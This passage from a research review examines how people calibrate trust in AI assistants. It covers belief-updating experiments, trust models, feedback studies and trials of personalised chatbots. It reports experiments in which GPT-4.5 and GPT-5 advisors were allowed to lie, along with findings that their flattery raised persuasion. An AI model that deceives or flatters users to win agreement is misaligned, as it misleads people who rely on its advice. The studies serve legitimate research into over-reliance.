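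For each question, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time. This produced 7,200 estimates.

How far the estimates should have moved depended partly on how firmly each person held their starting belief. The researchers inferred this from participants' own answers: before each task, they asked how accurate participants would think the AI was if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Someone who would go from 70% to 73% after one success gives their starting belief about as much weight as 10 observed answers, while someone who would go to 80% gives it the weight of only 2.

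Participants changed their estimates 52% as much as this standard required. For someone who starts at 70% with a weight of 10, three correct answers should raise the estimate to 77%, but at this rate they would raise it to only about 74%. The 52% figure is based on only 3,430 of the updates, because many people's answers to the hypothetical questions did not fit any sensible prior. Some, for example, expected a correct answer to lower their estimate. When the researchers included more people and assumed a weight for those without a usable one, the figure was 47–49%.

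People who update slowly are less likely to read too much into a lucky run, but they also hold on to mistaken confidence for longer. Suppose someone begins the grammar task expecting the AI to be right 80% of the time, again with a weight of 10. If the AI then gets seven of ten questions wrong, the estimate should fall to 55%, or (8 + 3) ÷ 20. A person who moves half as far is still at about 68%, more than double the true rate of 30%.

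These estimates were associated with whether participants let the AI answer. Ten points more belief in the AI went with about 21% higher odds of letting it answer, and ten points more self-confidence with about 14% lower odds, each with the other estimate held constant.

### Why an unmoved report need not mean an unmoved belief

Although estimates moved half as far as they should on average, most didn't move at all. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the estimates were identical to the one before, and that 76.4% had changed by less than five points.

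The slope in the table below compares the actual changes with the Bayesian ones, so a slope of 1 means they match on average.

| Estimates included | Slope |
| --- | --- |
| All that could be compared with the Bayesian standard | 0.494 |
| Leaving out task runs best described as "no updating" | 0.682 |
| Only task runs with at least two changes | 0.719 |
| Only estimates that changed | 0.949 |

Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people either learn correctly or don't learn at all, because the last row leaves out every case in which someone should have changed their estimate and didn't.

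A user's belief can also change while the estimate she reports stays the same. Suppose the woman with the personal assistant reports her confidence only in round tens. She starts at 70% with a weight of 20, and the assistant gets four answers right in a row. Her belief rises to 71.4%, 72.7%, 73.9% and then 75%, but she reports 70, 70, 70 and 80. To a researcher, she would seem to have failed to learn three times and then overreacted, even though her belief rose steadily.

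Rounding explains the many unchanged reports better than it explains the low average, since the jump to 80 makes up for the earlier changes she didn't report. Other participants may not have bothered to move a slider by one or two points, or may have grown tired. About 37% of estimates changed after each of the first three questions in a task, compared with 29–33% after later questions. But that decline is hard to interpret, because even a perfect learner makes smaller changes as evidence accumulates.

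Some participants never changed an estimate within a task in all 30 questions. Their estimates were off by an average of 29.5 percentage points at both the beginning and the end of a task. Among everyone else, the average error fell from 30.5 to 21.1 points. The feedback had contradicted both groups' estimates to almost the same degree.

### When a failure counts for more than a success

The Bayesian standard gives a success and a failure the same weight, but people often don't. The model of trust by Guo and Yang, which allows for this, keeps two running totals. Each success adds an amount *w*ₛ to the first total, each failure adds *w*_f to the second, and

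trust = first total ÷ (first total + second total)

In one of their illustrations, a success has a weight of 20 and a failure a weight of 50. The table shows a short sequence with these weights and invented starting totals of 140 and 60. The last column shows what would happen if failures also had a weight of 20.

| Outcome | First total | Second total | Trust | Trust with equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
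| Start | 140 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Correct | 160 | 60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Correct | 180 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Correct | 200 | 60 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Wrong | 200 | 110 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Correct | 220 | 110 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The single error lowers confidence by more than the three successes raised it. Fully reversing that drop would take nine correct answers in a row, compared with four if errors and successes had equal weight.

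An error also lowers trust less when it comes later. If this person had first seen 100 outcomes from a system that is right 80% of the time, their trust would have settled at around 0.62, well below the system's accuracy. One more error would then lower it by about one point instead of twelve.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task. Participants steered four drones and checked their camera images for threats with help from an imperfect automatic detector. They rated their trust after every trial. The model learned from each participant's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error in predicting the remaining ratings was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models.

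The model fitted some people badly. Guo and Yang call one such group "oscillators" because their trust kept rising and falling. Four participants reported almost no trust throughout. The model also assumes that the system's ability stays constant and that the user learns immediately whether each result was a success, which is seldom true of a chatbot's advice.

### How confidence spreads to other tasks

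Participants in the three-task experiment carried some of their confidence in the AI from one task to the next, although the tasks were unrelated and a rational user would have started afresh each time. If someone's belief in the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was 3.0 points higher in Biswas and colleagues' main analysis and 4.3 points higher in a simpler one.

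Part of this relationship may reflect personality, since an optimist will give high estimates for both tasks without learning anything from the first. The main analysis accounts for how optimistic each person generally is, which may be why its figure is lower. The random order of the tasks allows a better test of whether experience mattered. The AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted the starting estimate for the next, but it had no additional predictive value once the analysis included how accurate participants believed the AI had been. Experience with one task therefore seems to have affected the next estimate by changing what participants believed about the AI's accuracy.

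*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* suggests why impressions spread. In January 2023, 203 people each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set they guessed their own score and their partner's, and two-thirds of them then saw the real scores. The partner was an AI for some participants and another person for the rest, and the researchers matched the two kinds of partner for accuracy on each topic.

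Participants expected an AI's scores on different topics to be much more closely linked than another person's, even though the true links were similar. After the first round, those paired with a weak AI lowered their estimates for all four topics. They had already been underestimating it on maths and video games, so its poor results on the other two topics made those estimates less accurate. Participants learned to tell the AI's stronger topics from its weaker ones, but after all 16 sets their estimates for the different topics were still too close together.

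Vafa and colleagues studied this kind of inference with pairs of questions. They define the *human generalisation function* as a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly, given how it answered another. To measure it, they asked people how likely an unnamed model was to get a question right, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

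People didn't change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's minds. BERT predicted a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a correct one, which fits Guo and Yang's finding that failures usually affect people's confidence more than successes do.

When people did generalise from a success, they were sometimes badly wrong. Llama 2 70B correctly worked out an economic quantity but failed a basic arithmetic problem. It also correctly tracked which positions some football players had swapped, then got an almost identical question wrong. People who had seen the first answer became more confident that the second would be right.

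Inferences like these can make a better model less accurate in use, as with the hypothetical calculus model whose user wrongly assumed that it could do all mathematics. Vafa and colleagues looked for the same effect in eight real models by scoring how well people's expectations matched each model's results:

score = *yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the user's belief that it will be right, and *α* is how much more a wrong answer counts than a right one. For someone who will use a model only when at least 99% sure of it, *α* is 99. The researchers averaged the scores and divided by the highest possible average. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, when right and wrong answers counted equally. When *α* was 99, it scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca 7B scored highest, at 0.392.

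This reversal is weaker evidence than it seems. When *α* is 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and the results imply that people would have been a little over 60% confident on those questions whichever model they used. The best and worst models differ by only about one percentage point. The score is also divided by the highest possible average, which removes any credit for making fewer mistakes, GPT-4's main advantage. The study supports the claim that people who see a model succeed expect it to succeed on questions it gets wrong more strongly than it supports the claim that they would be safer with a weaker model.

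### Errors on easy and hard tasks

Two studies, one by Papenmeier and colleagues and one by Raux and Dreyfuss, found that people judged a system less accurate if its mistakes were on easy tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether such mistakes also make people use a system less.

Researchers showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool got one, three or five of them wrong, and the errors were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and would earn $0.50 each time it succeeded. The software drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid that price and got to use the tool. This gave people no reason to bid more or less than they thought the chance was worth.

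| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected winnings at the observed success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People bid less after seeing more errors, but it made no clear difference whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.16). Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's ratings of how useful AI is to them slightly more than errors on hard ones did. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

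The last column of the table, which is not from the study, shows what the chance would be worth to someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate. Participants had good reasons to bid less than this, since they had to write their own prompts and might have disliked the risk. But those reasons don't easily explain why bids fell by only 6 cents between one error and five, when the expected winnings fell by 20 cents. This small drop in bids is consistent with the slow updating in the three-task experiment.

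### Learning to read an overconfident system

Knowing how often a system is right doesn't help a user spot its wrong answers. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to spot them from the system's stated confidence. In each of 50 rounds, 200 participants watched moving dots for a second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the stated confidence could help.

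The AI was right half the time in every version of the task. In the overconfident version, its stated confidence was typically around 88% when it was right and 50% when it was wrong. Participants misread these figures at first but learned quickly:

| Version of the AI | Correct judgements, first ten rounds | Correct judgements, last ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
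| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten. By the researchers' criterion, 44% of participants never learned the reversed version, compared with fewer than 15% for each of the other versions.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two adjustable parts:

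log-odds of perceived accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of stated confidence

Here, *b* is a person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. Both change after each round based on the difference between what the person expected and what happened. The fitted values imply that participants initially thought an answer with a stated confidence of 50% was about 65% likely to be right, and that by the end of the overconfident version they thought such an answer was about 13% likely to be right. In the reversed version, *w* barely changed for participants who failed to learn the reversal and became negative for those who learned it.

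This is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The AI gave a number with every answer, and someone who used those numbers perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. Participants also got immediate feedback, which seems to matter a great deal. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people's reliance on an assistant changed over time when they received feedback, but not through use alone.

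### Early successes or high expectations

Users may overtrust chatbots because they infer too much from a few early successes, or because they start with high expectations and lower them too slowly. The experiments with feedback mostly support the second explanation.

On average, people's estimates moved half as far as the Bayesian ones, whereas Rabin's model of the law of small numbers predicts that people overreact to short runs of success and so would move further. Failures usually had more influence than successes. The effect on an unrelated task would be even smaller. Three correct guesses about the woman's habits should raise her estimate of the assistant's accuracy at such guesses from 70% to about 77%. If her estimate moves half as far and 30–43% of that change carries over to medicine, her confidence in its medical answers rises by only 1 to 1.5 points.

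Differences in people's starting expectations are much larger. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants' starting estimates were 8.4 points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. In the trivia experiment, people who received no feedback expected the AI to beat their own score by 3.0 questions out of 12, but another person to beat it by only 0.8. Feedback corrected the estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly. At the end, participants still rated the stronger AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person. The initial trust that Li and Steyvers found is consistent with these results.

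Not all users have high expectations, however. The students in Skitka's flight simulator underestimated their automated aid, and Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, cite an analysis suggesting that radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's advice about X-rays. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that people's opinions of a language model after using it depended more on whether it had met their expectations than on how well they had done with it. An oversold assistant may therefore lose users' trust, provided they can tell that it has fallen short.

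The first explanation still has some support. The estimates that changed did so by almost as much as they should have, so a few people may react strongly to a success even though the average reaction is weak. Small carry-over effects can also add up. If a year of good guesses raised the woman's confidence in the assistant by 30 points, the same carry-over rates would add 9 to 13 points to her confidence in its medical answers.

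None of these tasks used personal data, so we can only guess whether their carry-over rates apply to her assistant. A correct remark about her own life might impress her more than a correct answer about grammar, or she might see more clearly that the remark has nothing to do with medicine.

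## Advice whose accuracy the user never learns

In the experiments in the previous section, people usually learned after each answer whether the AI had been right. Someone who asks a chatbot for personal advice rarely finds out whether it was right. When researchers withheld this feedback, people followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row about as often as one that had always been right.

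### Why outcomes are a poor guide to advice

Jones and colleagues point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that feedback on advice may come late, depend on many other causes or never come. If the woman invests her bonus instead of paying off her student loan, she won't be able to compare the two for years. If she rewrites her CV as the assistant suggests and gets no interviews, the reason may be a weak job market. She may never learn whether she was right to raise an old quarrel with her sister.

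A good outcome can follow bad advice. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a user that ibuprofen is safe with her tablets, and that taking the two together noticeably harms one person in fifty. She has a 98% chance of feeling fine, so feeling fine is almost no evidence that the answer was right.

Even quick, clear results can be weak evidence of whether advice was good. Suppose good CV advice raises a job seeker's chance of an interview from 20% to 25%, while useless advice leaves it at 20%. She would learn little from the result of any one application. By the usual statistical standards, she would need more than 500 applications to detect the difference reliably.

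Researchers can use a control group to test whether a chatbot's advice helped, but a single user has no such comparison. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that about three-quarters of people who discussed a personal issue with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice, but they got no more lasting benefit to their well-being than people who chatted with it about hobbies.

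### Thirty puzzles and five conversations

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments, published in November 2026, on what people learn about an assistant with and without feedback. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, 15 about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool (it falls). In the first two experiments, participants got 49% right on average, no better than guessing.

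Participants then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" in a chat window and answered each one again. The conversations could last up to five minutes but usually took one or two. In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5. The researchers assigned it an answer to argue for and allowed it to lie.

The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. It argued for the correct answer every time with some participants, half the time with others and never with the rest. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of the four, so people could not judge it by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

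| Participants | Fifth question | Feedback after each conversation | Switched: assistant always right before | Switched: right half the time | Switched: never right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1: 123 students | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: 128 students | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: 106 students | One they were sure about and had right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
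| Experiment 3: 97 students | One they were sure about and had right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people relied less on an assistant with a bad record. In the first experiment, the difference between 95% and 61% is clear, although the 80% in between is not reliably different from either. Even after seeing the assistant proved wrong four times, 61% still switched. But their average confidence in their own answers to the fifth question was only 21%, and the researchers estimate that people this unsure would switch about 40% of the time by chance.

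Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. The second experiment was run at a different time from the first, so the students might have differed in some other way. The third experiment removed this doubt by randomly assigning people to get feedback or not. It was also a harder test of the assistant's influence, because participants were on average 95% confident in their answer to the fifth question and that answer was always right, so everyone who switched made a mistake.

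Among participants who got no feedback, 48% dropped a correct answer to follow an assistant that had always been wrong, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. The ten-point gap could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that people preferred the inaccurate assistant.

Feedback did not protect everyone. In the third experiment, people who had seen the assistant proved right four times had the highest error rate, 67%. Its record gave them good reason to believe it, which made them more vulnerable when it was wrong.

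### Where the trust came from

People relied heavily on the assistant from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to rely on it more as it proved accurate. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, 83% of people who disagreed with the assistant in their first conversation switched to its answer, before it had any track record.

People became less likely to follow an often-wrong assistant when they got feedback on the correct answers. In the first experiment, which gave this feedback, the share of people who switched to the assistant's answer when they disagreed with it fell from 77% in the first conversation to 54% in the fourth if the assistant was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% if it was never right. In the second experiment, where nobody learned the correct answers, this share showed no systematic change.

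The researchers conclude that people's trust in language models starts high and "is lost rather than gained". This is slightly too strong. In the third experiment, people who saw the assistant proved right relied on it more than people who used the same assistant without feedback (67% against 38%). In the fourth, a perfect record raised switching from 83% to 90%. That rise was not statistically significant, but the comparison was uneven because the assistant had argued for the truth more often in the first conversation than in the last. A fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned, found a rise from 74% to 90%. Confirmed successes probably do increase reliance when there is room for it to rise. But the main pattern fits the evidence on updating with feedback, where people's starting expectations mattered more than a few early successes.

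People without feedback did notice some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, those who disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. In the second experiment, they said afterwards that the always-right assistant had made fewer errors than the never-right one. Yet in the fifth conversation they relied on both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough of their own answer to keep it, but not sure enough to conclude the assistant was unreliable.

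Feedback didn't fully close this gap between belief and behaviour. In the first experiment, people rated the reliability of the assistant that was never right at only 2.5 out of 7, but most still took its advice on the last question. Students in Skitka's earlier study similarly followed a flight aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy.

People were better at resisting false answers when they were more confident in their own. Across the four experiments combined, people who were 90% confident in their answer were an estimated 17 percentage points more likely to switch to a true answer than to a false one. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. People often ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, so they may have little protection against false answers when they most want advice. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the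 answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

### Hints, human advisers and flattery

In the third experiment, another 217 students saw only a one-line message from "the LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct. Overall, 17% of them switched answers on the last question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

The assistant's record mattered for these hints too. With feedback, 25% of people switched if the earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People seem to have learned whether the assistant's answer was a useful clue, which doesn't require rapport. Conversation made them more likely to agree with the assistant, but there was no clear evidence that it made them give more weight to its record.

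The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Of the US adults recruited online, 140 received advice from GPT-5 and 123 received it from another participant. All of them got feedback on the advice. Across all five conversations, people advised by GPT-5 ended up with its answer 83% of the time, while those advised by another participant ended up with that person's answer 65% of the time. On the last question, 90% of people switched to GPT-5's answer if it had always been right, and 55% did if it had been right half the time. The difference was much smaller for human advisers, at 51% and 45%.

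These results don't show that people trust AI more than human experts, because the human advisers were ordinary participants who had just struggled with the same puzzles. About half the time, they had to argue against their own original answer. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long as theirs, and GPT-5 used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the human advisers.

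The researchers didn't tell participants whether their adviser was human, but 94% of those talking to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI. Participants with a human adviser guessed no better than chance, and they switched about equally often whether they thought the adviser was a human or an AI. This suggests that GPT-5's advantage came more from its arguments than from being an AI, but the experiment didn't test the two separately.

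Jones and colleagues also used a language model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. When the assistant flattered people who disagreed with it, their odds of switching were about 1.8 times as high, after accounting for other tactics. The assistant may have complimented people who were already changing their minds. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at the assistant's first message and found that the odds were 2.5 times as high.

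This is still a correlation, because nobody assigned flattery at random. Flattery also doesn't seem to be necessary for persuasion. GPT-5 was still very persuasive, though it used flattery in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

### How far the puzzles resemble personal advice

The first three experiments used psychology students at one US university. The fourth used a broader group of adults but gave all of them feedback, so the finding that people don't adjust without feedback comes entirely from students. The students had no financial reason to get the answers right. They also had all five conversations in one session, and people might learn more over months of use.

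The 48% figure does not estimate how often an ordinary chatbot talks people out of correct beliefs, mainly because the researchers told GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 to win people over, by lying if necessary. A commercial assistant normally gives the answer it rates as most likely and may say when it is unsure. The models are also dated, since OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is no longer its latest model.

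The questions were also reasoning puzzles rather than personal matters. The woman can judge a remark about her own habits from experience, but with drug interactions she is much like the students, because she can't tell from the conversation alone whether an answer is correct.

A user could check the advice against outside sources, but the experiments can't show how often people would, because the researchers told participants not to use such sources and excluded those who admitted doing so.

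### Who checks a chatbot's answer

Someone can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still miss the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) therefore separates scepticism, verification and reliance. Nearly all of the 18 studies it reviews measured reliance, but few measured the other two directly.

One recent experiment did record people's checking as it happened. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each page showed an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 and a button that opened a Google search. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

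| Questions on which the person opened a non-AI source | People |
| --- | --- |
| All six | 82 |
| Between one and five | 54 |
| None | 63 |

Most people therefore either checked every time or not at all. There was no detectable difference in how often they checked right and wrong answers. They checked more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but that belief was unreliable and also led them to reject correct answers. These figures probably overstate how much people check in everyday life, because participants had a search button on every page and knew the extension was recording their browsing.

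Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more checked outside sources less and agreed with the chatbot more, whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, the odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high for someone whose trust was one standard deviation higher. The researchers attribute this to people's existing trust, but they measured trust after the task, so some participants may have trusted chatbots less because they had checked and found mistakes.

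Checking more non-AI websites did not predict more accurate answers, but checking other AI tools or AI search summaries did. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflicted and had taken the wrong options from misleading search results. An ordinary search might help more on a question with a well-established answer, such as whether two common drugs interact.

The researchers also varied the chatbot's warmth. About half the participants used a neutral version, and the others used one that began its prepared answers with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm version. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked, or on how often they found the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. This is modest evidence that a friendly manner makes errors more convincing, since the study had 199 participants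 and the result only just reached significance (p = 0.03).

### When the question is medical

In a March poll by KFF (2026), a US health research organisation, 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. For mental health advice, the figure was 42%. These figures don't directly measure how many people checked the chatbot's advice, since some would have seen a provider anyway and may never have mentioned what the chatbot told them.

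The advice itself can determine whether a user finds out that it was wrong. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health assessed written test cases. It underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated that of 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. A user wrongly sent to a doctor will probably learn that the problem was minor, but one wrongly told to stay at home may learn of the mistake only if they get worse. Users may therefore discover more of the false alarms than of the false reassurances, and conclude that the chatbot is too cautious.

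A model's test score also poorly predicts how well its users will do. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it, across ten clinical scenarios. These participants did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used their ordinary resources. Some of the failure may therefore arise in the exchange between person and chatbot, even when the model could have given the right answer. The researchers could detect the failure because they knew the correct answer to each scenario, but a person with a real symptom has no such answer to check against.

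Frequent users are nevertheless more confident that they can spot false health information from AI. In a June poll by KFF (2026), 69% of those who used AI for health information at least monthly felt able to tell what was true, compared with 51% of those who used it occasionally or never. Practice may have improved their judgement, or people who already felt confident may use chatbots more. The experiments give little reason to rely on this confidence. In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers. Jones and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to mislead.

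## Whether personalisation raises trust and reliance

Several experiments have given some people a chatbot that has information about them and others a similar chatbot that has none. In most of these experiments, the information made little or no difference to how competent or helpful people found the chatbot. In two, it made the chatbot less persuasive or less trusted. People who feel that a chatbot adapts to them do tend to trust it more, but this doesn't show that giving a chatbot personal information raises trust.

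### What surveys of users show

*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who used chatbots for emotional support. With other perceptions held constant, people who rated their chatbot one standard deviation higher on personalisation rated it about 0.26 standard deviations higher on trust. Perceived privacy had a stronger link with trust, at 0.49. The link between personalisation and trust was strongest in France, Germany and the Netherlands. In the UK and US, it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

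Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Komiak and Benbasat in which people who found a recommendation system more personalised trusted it more. They also cite a study in which personalised health advice from AI increased trust. In shopping, the extra trust can be reasonable, because good recommendations depend largely on knowing someone's taste.

The survey can't show that personalisation causes trust. People who already trust a chatbot probably tell it more about themselves, which gives it more to personalise with. Participants also rated personalisation and trust in the same questionnaire, so someone who likes her chatbot may have rated it highly on everything. The analysis also left out the roughly 70% of valid responses that came from people who didn't use chatbots for emotional support.

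A chatbot can seem personal without having any personal data. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial comparing warm chatbots that sought a relationship with the user and cold ones that avoided it. Among people whose chatbot could not see earlier conversations, those with a warm chatbot rated it 13 points more personalised on a 100-point scale than those with a cold one. Surveys of perceived personalisation may therefore also measure warmth.

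### Five days of relationship advice

The most direct test is Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots and analysed the results of 992 who completed the study. Everyone first filled in a questionnaire about their personality, values, work, hobbies and recent life events, which typically took 26 minutes. On each of the next five days, they talked with their chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes about a relationship topic, such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation.

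The control chatbot had no information about the user. The memory chatbot received a running summary of the previous days' conversations, and the third chatbot received a summary of the questionnaire. Participants rated the memory chatbot 0.67 standard deviations more personalised than the control, and the third chatbot 0.79 standard deviations more.

People's opinions of all three chatbots improved over the five days. Ratings of competence rose by 0.14 points per session, and personalisation did not detectably change that rate. The table shows four other measures.

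| Average change per session | Control | Extra change with memory | Extra change with questionnaire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Usefulness | +0.14 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Depth of what people felt they had shared | +0.11 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| Advice uptake | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.05 |

Of the extra changes, only the 0.05 for advice uptake was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.046). Average closeness over the week was 4.16 with the control chatbot, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the questionnaire. The margins of error rule out an average advantage of more than about 0.3 points for either personalised chatbot. Closeness rose by about 0.6 points over four further days of use, whichever chatbot people had. Repeated use may not explain all of that rise, because the topics also changed from day to day.

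At the end of the week, participants did a task designed to detect over-reliance. The chatbot suggested possible and impossible alternative uses for a household object, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible ones. Participants with a personalised chatbot accepted about as many impossible suggestions as the control group. Those with the memory chatbot accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions on average, a small difference (d = 0.17, p = 0.027).

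Accepting a plausible suggestion is not a mistake, so this result is not evidence of over-reliance. It is also exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The result also does not show that memory affected acceptance of plausible suggestions more than impossible ones. The estimated effect of memory for impossible suggestions was an extra 0.12, with a margin of error of about 0.4, so it could have been nearly as large as the effect for plausible ones.

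The clearest effect of personalisation was lower reported advice uptake after the first session, by 0.34 points in the memory group and 0.39 in the questionnaire group, compared with the control group. By the fifth session, the gap had roughly halved for the questionnaire group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that users may resist a chatbot that seems to know them before they have built rapport with it.

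That explanation doesn't fit the memory group, whose chatbot had no memories on the first day. The researchers point out that both personalised chatbots had different instructions from the control. For example, they were told to give very few generic responses and to match the user's tone. A chatbot told to be personal without any information about the user might give awkward advice, so the instructions may explain the first-day gap better than anything the chatbots knew.

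Memory may also have led people to reveal more. The number of personal details in participants' messages grew faster with the memory chatbot than in the control group, although participants did not report sharing more. If this continued outside the experiment, a chatbot with memory would have more and more personal information to use, even if users' opinion of it stayed the same.

### A month with a chatbot that remembers

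Kirk and colleagues ran a larger and longer trial, in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional topics or UK politics. The researchers mainly varied how warm the model was, but they also randomised whether it had access to the user's earlier conversations.

People clearly noticed the memory, rating how much the chatbot remembered at 84 out of 100 when it had access to their history and 33 when it didn't. But memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health. The trial would probably have detected a large effect, because its estimate of how warmth affected helpfulness had a margin of error of about two points out of 100, and the memory comparison was probably about as precise.

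Memory led users to place the chatbot 3 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and to rate AI 4.5 points higher for seeming conscious. Warmth had larger effects on both, at 14.5 and 11 points. After four weeks, users whose chatbot had memory found it no more helpful than other users found theirs, though seeing a chatbot as slightly more like a friend might eventually lead people to trust its answers more.

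A smaller field study gave a chatbot information that users could not easily have typed themselves. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) followed 60 adults from a university community who discussed their stress with a chatbot every other day for four weeks. Half wore a smart ring that recorded their sleep, heart rate and activity, and their chatbot compared each day's data with their personal average. The other half had a chatbot that remembered only past conversations.

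In the final questionnaire, 44% of the ring group praised how well the chatbot tailored its responses, compared with 14% of the other group. More of the ring group also agreed that it understood their situation (62% against 39%), though that difference could be due to chance. But the two groups rated the recommendations about equally, and most people in both found the suggestions generic or repetitive.

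Nearly half of the ring group reported sensor or tracking problems, such as runs that the ring recorded as swimming. One participant slept well and got a high sleep score from the ring, but the chatbot told them they had slept badly.

Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with this kind of information may earn trust, but they did not measure trust or reliance directly. They also did not assign participants at random. Participants responded to different flyers, one of which advertised the ring, so the ring group may have been keener on personal data from the start.

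### Arguments framed in the user's terms

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), who also recorded how people check a chatbot's answers, tested in *Personalized to Persuade* whether tailoring an argument makes it more convincing. They told 407 people in the UK about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again.

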